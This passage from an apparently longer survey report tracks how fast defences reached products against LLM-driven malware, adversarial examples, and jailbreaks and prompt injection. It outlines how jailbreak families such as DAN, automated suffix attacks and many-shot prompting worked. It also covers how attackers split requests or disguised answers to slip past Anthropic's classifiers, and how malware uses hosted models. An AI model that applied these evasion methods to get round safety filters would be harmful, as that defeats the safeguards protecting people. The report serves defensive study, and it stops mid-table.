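In July 2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry representative, with a malicious program disguised as a PDF. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national response team, named the program LameHug in its advisory *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. Most malware of this kind contains ready-made commands for listing a computer's hardware and copying its documents. LameHug instead contained plain-English descriptions of these tasks, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model hosted on Hugging Face. It then ran the commands the model returned.

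Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the same malware PromptSteal, had seen APT28 using it in June. Its analysts also found PromptFlux, which uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. In the samples they examined, the self-rewriting function was switched off and the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer. Therefore, only PromptSteal fits Axios's account, which described both strains as used in a real attack.

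PromptLock is ransomware that uses a locally run copy of gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, to write the scripts that search, steal and encrypt files. The security company ESET announced it on 26 August 2025, in a post that HackerNoobTips' *The Dawn of AI-Powered Malware* reproduces. PromptLock later turned out to be an academic prototype.

HonestCue followed in September. It prompts Gemini for the code of its second stage, which downloads and runs another piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that HonestCue was made by a single developer or small group still testing the idea, partly because one account had uploaded all the samples to VirusTotal. The uploads were possibly meant to check which antivirus engines would detect them.

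The oldest example may be MalTerminal, which SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, presented in September 2025. The blogger Brown notes that it called a 2023 interface that OpenAI has since retired, which hints at its age. MalTerminal used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reports that there is no evidence anyone used it in an attack, and that it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers.

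| Malware | First known use in an attack | First public report | First public detection rule | Action by the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug (PromptSteal) | June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Date unknown | Unknown |
| PromptLock | None known | 26 August 2025 | Date unknown | None possible on a local copy |
| MalTerminal | None known | September 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI retired the interface it called; no targeted action known |
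| PromptFlux | None known; Google found it in early June 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Unknown | Google disabled the associated accounts and other assets; date unknown |
| HonestCue | None known; samples seen in September 2025 | 12 February 2026 | Unknown; Google released identifying data with its report | Unknown |
| PromptSpy (Android) | Unknown | By 11 May 2026 | By 11 May 2026, in Play Protect | Google blocks known versions on phones |

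Only LameHug has both a known month of first use and a date of first report. The attacks began in June 2025, and CERT-UA published its advisory on 17 July, between 17 and 46 days later. Seven of those days passed after CERT-UA learned of the emails on 10 July. Zahorulko's *UAC-0001 (APT28) Attack Detection* then offered detection rules to customers of the security company SOC Prime. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that many security teams use to organise their detection rules, created its entry for the malware on 21 April 2026, nine months after the advisory.

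Google waited about five months to describe PromptFlux publicly, and roughly as long for HonestCue. In the meantime, it could act on its own model and accounts, but other toolmakers had no public description to work from. The delay probably did little harm, since neither program had a known victim.

Even the order of these discoveries is uncertain. Splunk's *Analytics Story* describes PromptLock as the first known malware to use generative AI in an attack, MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes LameHug that way, and SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* suggests it was MalTerminal. The delay for the whole technique could therefore be measured from PromptLock, a laboratory prototype, from LameHug, which was discovered because somebody noticed an odd email, or from MalTerminal, an undated test program.

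### Fixed prompts and revocable keys

Malware that queries a language model has so far been easier to stop than its novelty suggests, because it has to contain its prompts. The scripts that the model writes for PromptLock can vary each time, but the prompts are static, as ReversingLabs points out. An antivirus company can write an ordinary signature for the prompts and ignore the scripts.

SentinelLABS looked for unreported LLM-enabled malware by searching files for access keys and prompts. Most attackers use commercial models, which require an access key, and each provider's keys have a recognisable format. The researchers searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for these formats and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of these files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose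 MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The researchers also searched for text that looked like a prompt and used a language model to judge whether it was malicious. The searches found MalTerminal and several attack tools.

The key search comes closer to covering the technique than a signature for LameHug would, because it found programs that its makers had not seen. But it mostly finds software written by careless developers, so it can only give analysts a list to look through. A product that automatically blocked every file on that list would mainly block legitimate software.

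The access key is also a weak point for the attacker. If the provider revokes it, every copy of the malware that relies on it immediately loses access to the model, even on computers with no antivirus software, and nobody has to install anything. This was especially simple with PromptFlux because Google both found the malware and ran the model. In other cases, the provider first has to learn which key to revoke, and the attacker can put a new one in the next version. APT28 probably used stolen Hugging Face keys for LameHug, so if one had been revoked, the group would only have had to find another.

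Finally, code from a language model still has to do what malware does. The commands that LameHug receives call standard Windows utilities and copy documents in bulk to one folder, and Splunk recommends watching for this behaviour. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples of AI-enabled malware and found only 12 of them on computers that its main product protects. The rest, about 97%, existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, using the same behavioural methods that stop conventional malware. The company has an interest in this result, and the count would miss any sample that its products failed to recognise. Still, the small number found on customers' computers is consistent with the table, in which many of the programs have no known victim.

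### Fresh code and local models

Some of these advantages could disappear. HonestCue turns the model's answer into a program in memory and leaves no file of that stage on disk, so a scanner has nothing to hash and a customer's machine has nothing to send in. Its prompts are also harder to hunt for, because each one asks for a short program that a developer might ordinarily request. The Google analysts doubt that anyone would consider such a prompt malicious out of context.

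Malware that rewrites its own code can still be detectable if parts of it have to stay the same. One variant of PromptFlux asks Gemini to rewrite all of its code every hour, which would defeat signatures based on the old code. But each new version needs the same access key and decoy program to work, so a signature for either would still detect it.

PromptLock was only a prototype, but it matters because a model that runs locally needs no commercial key and no provider can switch it off. A model the size of gpt-oss:20b is hard to bring along, though, because it takes up many gigabytes, and it would be slow on an ordinary office computer. QuietVault, which steals developers' login credentials and which Google has seen in real operations, avoids these problems by using AI tools that the victim has already installed. Defenders can still look for its prompt, but there may be no attacker's account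 to close.

Attackers can also use a model before the attack and leave it out of the malware. Larsen (2026), of the Google team, describes two malware families, CanFail and LongStream, that contain large amounts of AI-written decoy code to get past tools that inspect files without running them. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* adds that the targets were Ukrainian organisations. Such a file needs no key or prompt, so SentinelLABS' method would not find it. However, decoy code has little effect on behavioural rules, because the program still has to carry out its malicious actions.

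DeepLocker, which IBM researchers presented in August 2018, shows how hard it is to measure the delay before detection when a technique becomes public before any known criminal use. It encrypts the malicious part of a program and uses a neural network to produce the key only when it recognises the intended victim, for example by face through a webcam. Until then, an analyst who has the file cannot easily tell what it does or whom it targets. Toolmakers have had more than eight years to prepare since publication, but with no known criminal use, there is no first attack to measure from and no sample from a real attack on which to test a product. Once the program unlocks, it still has to steal or encrypt something, and a behavioural rule might detect it then.

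## Adversarial examples, from research paper to product

Spam filters, phishing detectors and many antivirus products contain classifiers, and adversarial examples can in principle fool all of them. Researchers have published thousands of papers on the problem, but vendors have put few of the proposed defences into products. The defences that shipped mostly dealt with tricks that attackers were already using or that somebody had publicly demonstrated.

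### From the first paper to a public catalogue

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described adversarial examples in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and in one set a well-known classifier labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise did much less damage. One network still recognised about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could barely read them, but none of the digits altered to fool it. Many altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker could create them using their own model.

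A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster way to produce such images. Research toolkits followed. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) described CleverHans, a free library, in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. It gave researchers standard versions of the known attacks, because a defence can look strong just because its makers tested it with a badly written attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes IBM's toolkit, which also covered older kinds of model, such as decision trees, and included ways to detect altered inputs.

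Security companies became involved later. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (October 2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a list of attack techniques compiled with MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue. Microsoft then released Counterfit, which automates attacks from IBM's toolbox and a similar library for text. Microsoft uses it to test its own AI services. The matrix became ATLAS, a public catalogue. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website with 30 techniques and 13 case studies.

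| Step | Date | Months since the previous step | Months since the first paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper on deep networks | December 2013 | – | 0 |
| Faster method | December 2014 | 12 | 12 |
| CleverHans | October 2016 | 22 | 34 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | July 2018 | 21 | 55 |
| Adversarial ML Threat Matrix | October 2020 | 27 | 82 |
| Counterfit | May 2021 | 7 | 89 |
| ATLAS | June 2021 | 1 | 90 |

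The path took seven and a half years, and none of these steps blocked an attack on anyone's computer. The toolkits help developers reproduce attacks and test models, and the catalogue helps security teams learn about the attacks. Microsoft dates the first academic warnings about attacks on machine learning to 2004, and counting from then would make the path longer, although researchers were working with simpler models at the time.

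*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 toolkits and found that only five had received a code change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. CleverHans was among the inactive ones. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, the paper estimates that the median toolkit becomes inactive after about 3.4 years. An inactive toolkit may still run, but a developer who relies on it could miss newer attacks. Few of the 28 supported language models well.

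### Adversarial training and its costs

The first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks also contained an early version of adversarial training, the main defence. This defence trains the model on altered inputs that fool it, and the developer has to keep making new ones because the model changes as it learns.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on ordinary and altered inputs together. If *x* is an ordinary input, *y* its correct label and *x′* the altered version, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

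α × loss(*x*, *y*) + (1 − α) × loss(*x′*, *y*)

The loss is large when the model's answer is wrong. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives both inputs equal weight.

Most of the extra computing goes into making *x′*. Szegedy and colleagues ran a separate search for each altered image, which made training on large numbers of them impractical. The faster method needs only one gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Ordinary training performs a similar calculation once per step, so adding one altered copy of each input roughly doubles the work. Stronger attacks repeat the calculation, and training against an attack with ten repetitions takes about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. Papernot and colleagues reported that a repeated version gave the best protection on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, so developers who wanted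 better protection needed more computing.

On the same digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, using a network with nearly seven times as many units per layer as the original. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly. But its average confidence on the adversarial examples it misclassified was still 81.4%. The researchers also tested it with the same kind of attack they used in training, and many later defences that passed such tests failed when attackers adapted to them.

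The loss of accuracy is clearer for malware. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), earlier researchers found that retraining a malware classifier on adversarial examples drastically increased its false positives. This is probably because a classifier trained to flag malware disguised as an ordinary document will also flag some ordinary documents. Training against altered malware is also harder than training against altered images. An attacker who wants an altered photograph to look unchanged can make only small changes, but a malware author can add as much material as they like if the program still works. The classifier's developer therefore has to cover a much wider range of changes and check that each altered file still runs.

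### What companies knew and what they wanted

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for Microsoft (*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 2020). All 28 considered the security of their AI systems important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. When the researchers asked which attack would harm the organisation most, ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was mainly worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware.

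The study's best-known finding is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, a figure Microsoft repeated when it announced the Threat Matrix and Counterfit. The detailed results give 22 out of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The higher figure seems to count those three as lacking tools, though the proportion is almost the same either way. The sample is a larger limitation, because it included no start-ups and came mostly from security-sensitive fields. Organisations in less sensitive fields may well have been even less prepared.

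Only two of the organisations built their models from scratch. The others used software frameworks such as TensorFlow or bought machine learning as a service, and their security analysts often assumed that these products already resisted attacks. If the suppliers expect customers to add the protection, the models remain unprotected.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists four further studies from 2021 and 2022 with similar results. In one, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. In another, researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

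A newer survey gives little evidence of whether these views have changed. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some recruited through a conference in 2023. People with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. However, the researchers ran six such comparisons on 12 people, and neither cybersecurity result would be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

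The research was also a poor match for the companies most likely to buy a defence. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five ran experiments on a real machine-learning system. An antivirus company wanting to use this work would usually have had to adapt it to a different kind of data before measuring its effect on the false positive rate.

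In a real product, the classifier may also be only a small part of the protection. When someone posts spam on Facebook, the company first looks for signs of automation, then for a fake or stolen account, then for unusual behaviour, and finally uses a classifier to examine the content. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and sending thousands of test posts would trigger the automation check. A more robust classifier would improve only the last of these four layers.

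### Whether vendors were right to wait

Microsoft argued in 2020 that businesses were neglecting a real threat. It reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over the previous four years, but its announcement gave no count. It also quoted a forecast by the research company Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would involve adversarial examples, poisoning or stolen models. This forecast combined three techniques and was not based on past attacks.

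A 2021 competition provides better evidence of neglect. Contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but got past seven machine-learning detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, including a one-person team that needed 12 days. The detectors were weak against a skilled attacker with some patience, although the competition could not show how many criminals would make the effort.

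Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages from a security company's phishing detector to find out what criminals were doing. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers looked through about half, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched a company's logo, changed the style of its name, or left the logo out. None of these changes requires computing a gradient, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove how any particular page was made.

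Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic explanation for this. The expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many attacks with nothing obvious in common, not calculating the best alteration. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when its detectors were already missing many attacks of more common kinds.

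Later papers broadly support waiting, but they add less evidence than their number suggests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from ATLAS, and notes that academics had carried out some of the attacks without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences for network intrusion detection add a lot of overhead and achieve little, since outsiders can't access the model's gradients. However, it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that real attacks are absent.

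Their phishing study included only pages that made the detector uncertain, but a fully successful adversarial example makes a model confident in the wrong answer. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, the network without adversarial training misclassified altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. If a phishing page had worked this well, the detector would have passed it as harmless and the analysts would never have seen it. Even without gradients, attackers may be searching systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes.

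The disagreement is partly about what counts as an adversarial example. A phishing page with a blurred logo is one in the broad sense, but most researchers studied changes that are nearly invisible. Adversarial training on such changes would probably have done little against a page with no logo at all. On this evidence, vendors were mostly right not to rush out the defences researchers offered. They had less excuse for leaving detectors open to distorted logos and text, which phishers had been using for decades.

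### Monotonic classifiers in Microsoft Defender

Malware authors use a similarly simple trick, padding a malicious file with material from harmless software so that an ordinary classifier is less likely to flag it. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) proposed a classifier that malware can't evade by padding.

Suppose a classifier adds 4 points if a program reads saved passwords and 3 if it hides its own code, subtracts 5 if it contains text typical of computer games, and blocks anything that scores 5 or more. A password stealer that hides its code scores 7, so the classifier blocks it. If the attacker adds some game text, the score drops to 2 and the file gets through. A monotonic classifier cannot subtract points for anything a file contains, so the score would stay at 7 and it would still block the file.

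A classifier treats each file as a list of features, *x*, and gives it a score, *f*(*x*). The classifier is monotonic if *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*) whenever every feature in *x′* is at least as large as the same feature in *x*. Padding can only increase features, for example by changing "contains this" from 0 to 1, so it can never lower a monotonic classifier's score.

The attacker could still lower the score by removing something suspicious. Incer and colleagues therefore kept only features that are hard to remove without breaking the malware, such as the files it opens and the system functions it uses. They dropped features that attackers can easily change, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. A signature from a trusted software company normally makes a file look safer. They instead recorded a missing signature as suspicious, because a signature is easy to remove but hard for an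 attacker to obtain.

This protection lowers the detection rate. On files from 2011 to 2014, with about 1% false positives, an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware and the monotonic one 61.9%. The researchers recovered most of the difference by blocking a file if either classifier flagged it. With the thresholds adjusted to keep false positives at about 1%, the combination detected 73%. The monotonic classifier accounted for 56 percentage points of this, and padding could not hide any of those files. An attacker could still hide the files in the other 17 points, which only the ordinary classifier caught.

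Those figures came from a laboratory test, and a 1% false positive rate would be too high for automatic blocking. The classifier also needed regular retraining. The version trained on files up to March 2013 detected 57% of the malware that appeared right afterwards, but it detected only 44% of the malware from June 2014 and produced more false positives.

Incer and colleagues presented their paper in March 2018. Microsoft, which credits the paper as the inspiration, put its first monotonic models into Defender's cloud service in late 2018, seven to nine months later. The new models run alongside the ordinary ones, much as in the paper's combined version. Microsoft reported that they detect less malware overall, but that one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. Microsoft gave no matching figure for false positives.

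Microsoft also departed from the paper by making its monotonic models ignore signatures, because criminals had obtained valid certificates by impersonating registered businesses. LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and hit industrial companies, was one of the families with a valid signature.

The defence reached the product seven to nine months after it was published. The delay was longer if measured from the first use of padding, because attackers were already using it when the defence was published. Incer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding dummy content cut a PDF malware detector's detection rate from 100% to 33%.

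Researchers have continued to develop the idea. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to a log of what a program does as it runs, so that harmless-looking actions can't cancel out suspicious ones. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are processed suitably. *More Is Never Less* (2026) aims to make this protection practical.

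### Cylance's antivirus and Gmail's spam filter

In July 2019, researchers publicly bypassed the antivirus software of Cylance, a company that relied heavily on machine learning. They added a large amount of text from a computer game to several well-known malicious programs, and the classifier no longer treated them as malware. Cylance fixed the problem soon afterwards. The demonstration had saved it most of the work of noticing and reproducing the attack, and its engineers could test a fix on the modified files.

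A quick fix of this kind may not protect against padding in general. If an antivirus company taught its model to ignore text from one game, the next attacker could use text from another. Microsoft's monotonic models, which had been running for more than six months by then, were designed to ignore harmless additions from any source.

Google's case involves altered spelling. A spam filter has to turn words into numbers before it can classify a message. If it looks words up in a fixed list, it may not recognise one in which the spammer has swapped a letter for a digit. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described an encoder that works from the characters instead, trained on pairs of words so that a misspelt word gets nearly the same numbers as the original. Models that used it were much more resistant to altered spelling and performed about as well as their rivals on ordinary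 text.

Google then put RETVec into Gmail's spam filter. Google's own employees had built the encoder, and Gmail's users didn't have to install anything. Even so, the defence came long after spammers had started misspelling words, and similar tricks still get past some newer guardrails on language models.

### Why these defences reached products

In all three cases, the defence was for a particular product, and the product's owner could change it and could see the abuse, or at least a convincing demonstration of it. Microsoft had malware with harmless features in its own data, Google had misspelt spam, and Cylance had a public bypass of its own product. By contrast, the operator of a network intrusion detector has little reason to act after reading that nobody has ever caught an attacker using gradients.

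The owner could also measure how much a fix would hurt performance before releasing it. Microsoft could use Incer and colleagues' paper, which reported a loss of about 13 percentage points and a way to avoid most of it. Google could compare spam filters with and without the new encoder, and Cylance could run a modified classifier on ordinary software and count the false alarms. A company considering adversarial training had a harder decision, because it would have to pay for the extra computing and accept more false positives to stop an attack it had not yet seen.

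Three successes are not enough to show that these conditions cause fast fixes, since other products may have met them and stayed vulnerable for years. Phishing detectors are nearly a counterexample. Their makers could see distorted logos every month in the pages that reached their analysts, but in 2022 distorted logos still evaded detection.

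## Jailbreaks and prompt injection, from first report to safeguard

Some well-known jailbreaks worked for most of 2023, even though the provider of a hosted language model can see attacks in its own traffic and can change the model or its filters without asking users to install anything. Google and Microsoft had much the same advantages with their classifiers, where lags were short. Defences against jailbreaks have improved a great deal since 2023, at least for the most dangerous requests, but prompt injection still has no complete fix.

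### Four possible repairs

When a new jailbreak prompt spreads on a forum, the provider has four possible repairs. The table gives rough estimates of how long each takes for a hosted model, once engineers have a working example of the attack.

| Repair | Time to build and test | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Block known strings | Minutes to hours | The published prompt and close copies |
| Change the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) | Hours to days | Some rewordings, depending on how well the model follows the new instruction |
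| Add or retrain a guardrail | Days to weeks | Variants that resemble its training examples |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Potentially the whole technique, though rarely all of it in practice |

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes keyword rules as computationally light but easy to evade by paraphrasing. Classifiers are more robust, but they add computation to each request and give attackers a new target. Retraining the model takes the most resources, and developers have to repeat it as jailbreaks change. It can also affect everything else the model does, so developers have more to test before release.

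A new system prompt is quick to write, and most of the delay comes from testing it. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, point out that a proper test can take thousands of attack prompts, and that developers have to repeat it for every new model or system prompt. To reduce this testing, they compared how 82 models answered the same questions. They could then identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models fairly reliably with about 50 test prompts instead of 2,622. A defensive prompt tuned on one model also tended to work on models that behaved similarly, and tuning on three well-chosen models provided most of the benefit for the whole collection.

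A provider can combine repairs by blocking the published prompt on the first day, retraining its guardrail over the next fortnight and adding the new examples to the training data for its next model.

### How long jailbreak prompts circulated in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters. A cluster is closer to a technique than a single prompt is. The small clusters, about nine in ten of the total, circulated for 42 days on average, and the 11 largest for 208 days. One of the best known of the largest clusters, built around a persona called DAN ("do anything now"), first appeared in the collection on 8 January 2023, and its latest variant dates from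 11 October.

How long a prompt circulates is an imperfect measure of how long it worked, because people may keep sharing one that has stopped working or abandon a working one for something better. The researchers therefore tested prompts from the 11 large clusters on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the 6 November version. The jailbreaks account for only part of the early success rates. GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak, since many of them asked for things like legal or financial advice.

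These prompts therefore still worked 156 days after DAN first appeared in the collection, and an effective fix arrived within 302 days of that date. The dates could differ for users of ChatGPT's own website, which may have had other safeguards. An application set to use the March version would have stayed exposed even after November. Hosted models can also have an installation stage if customers are allowed to stay on an old version.

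OpenAI's November repair stopped most of the published jailbreak prompts, apparently by recognising the prompts themselves. GPT-3.5 now refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a known jailbreak prompt, which led Shen and colleagues to suspect an undisclosed safeguard. The repair did not yet cover the underlying technique. Rewording or misspelling the prompts raised their average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and raised the most effective prompt's rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

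External guardrails helped little at the time. Of the three the researchers tested, OpenAI's moderation service worked best, lowering the attacks' average success rate by 9.1 percentage points. The other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points.

Some attackers also delayed discovery by keeping their prompts private. Prompts from one Discord cluster took 142 days to reach Reddit, and the researchers found messages asking members not to post them in public, where they might be detected.

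### From published attacks to defences and test tools

Published attacks are easier to date. The automated suffix attack, which uses a computer search to generate jailbreaks, appeared in July 2023. By September, about two months later, other researchers had tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter worked because the generated text looked like gibberish. It lost much of its value in October, when two new automated attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, produced readable text. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) note in *Rapid Response* that such attacks can get past this kind of filter.

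A broader defence took until January 2025, 18 months after the suffix attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a filter on the model's answers that mitigates both the suffix attack and many-shot jailbreaking, a technique that Anthropic's researchers had published in April 2024. Such a filter can cover several techniques at once because a harmful answer looks much the same whichever technique produced it.

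There was also a narrower defence against many-shot jailbreaking from the start. Anthropic had briefed other developers before publication, and it reported that checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model had cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. By November 2024, the attack never succeeded against GPT-4o in tests by Peng and colleagues.

Open test tools make it easier for engineers to reproduce an attack. Two of the best known are garak, a language model scanner from 2023 that Nvidia now maintains, and PyRIT, which Microsoft released in February 2024. Both now include the suffix attack. Other open test suites help show when anyone could first test for each technique. The table gives the latest possible date, since another tool may have included the technique sooner.

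| Technique | Published | In an open test tool, at the latest | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated suffix attack | July 2023 | February 2024 (HarmBench) | 7 |
| PAIR | October 2023 | February 2024 (HarmBench) | 4 |
| ReNeLLM | November 2023 | March 2024 (EasyJailbreak) | 4 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | April 2024 | November 2024 (RapidResponseBench) | 7 |
| Crescendo | April 2024 | November 2024 (RapidResponseBench) | 7 |
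| Skeleton Key | June 2024 | November 2024 (RapidResponseBench) | 5 |

For adversarial examples, nearly three years passed between the first paper on deep networks and the release of the test tool CleverHans. Jailbreaks appeared in test tools within months, and some researchers released attack code with their papers. Reproducing a published jailbreak therefore probably causes little of the delay. When Microsoft announced the Skeleton Key jailbreak, it recommended that developers test for it with tools such as PyRIT, but developers who find that their system is vulnerable still have to fix it.

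### Training a filter from one example

Peng and colleagues studied how well a provider could block a jailbreak technique after seeing only a few successful prompts. They tested every technique in the table except the suffix attack, plus one that uses ciphers. For each technique, a language model read the observed example and wrote 1,000 similar prompts. The researchers used these prompts to build five kinds of defence, then tested each defence on new prompts of the same kind and on unseen variants.

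The most effective defence was retraining a guardrail, Meta's Llama Guard 2. With one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% for unseen variants, averaged over three protected models. String rules that a language model wrote from the same examples cut the success rate more than 15-fold for prompts of the same kind but did considerably worse on the variants. Adding a protective instruction to the user's prompt, which is close to changing the system prompt, sometimes worked better on the variants than on the original attacks. However, it barely improved when the model supplied more examples.

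Most of the guardrail's advantage came from the extra prompts. When the researchers trained it on only the single observed example, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both kinds of test. With 1,000 extra prompts per technique, about 1.3% succeeded.

The retrained guardrail refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. However, the researchers measured this on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and had also used WildChat conversations in training. They acknowledge that the guardrail may have partly adapted to WildChat, so a provider could see more false refusals on its own traffic.

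This experiment is encouraging for the build stage, but it assumes that somebody has already noticed the attack. The provider needs a way to recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, such as a slower classifier that reviews answers users have already received. This delay may be acceptable if an attacker needs weeks of help to do any damage, but a filter trained the next day comes too late if one answer is enough. The researchers also chose the unseen variants themselves, and an attacker who knows how the filter learns might find harder ones.

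### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main defence is meant to work without waiting for an example of a new attack. Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, that lists what the model may and may not help with. For instance, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then writes thousands of harmless and harmful requests and answers based on the rules. Software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results.

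One classifier checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate goes above a threshold, the system stops the answer. To cover a new subject, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data, which should be faster than collecting real attacks.

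Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by asking people to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered a prize of up to $15,000. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. One report initially looked like a success because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

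The prototype was too expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives results for an improved version. On 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, an increase that was not statistically significant.

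Human attackers tested the improved version in a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. It held for five days before four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, somewhat more than the minimum estimate for the prototype test, but over one week instead of two months. The number of days a defence lasts therefore depends partly on how many people attack it at once.

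In two ways, the demonstration was harder on the classifiers than real use would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the classifiers after the first success.

Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about four months after the paper and 22 months after the suffix attack. They cover only a narrow group of very dangerous subjects. The model's own training is still the main safeguard against other requests, such as those for an insulting poem or help with a scam.

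### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer could not interpret it. Participants in the February 2025 demonstration had already used such disguises. These attacks also made the model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. This loss of accuracy offers some protection, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

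The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This made attacks harder but increased the computation required by half. They then reduced the computation by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious conversations to a better one. In the final version, a probe does the screening. It is a very simple classifier that reads the numbers the protected model already computes as it writes, so running it takes almost no extra computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores for the final decision.

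| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
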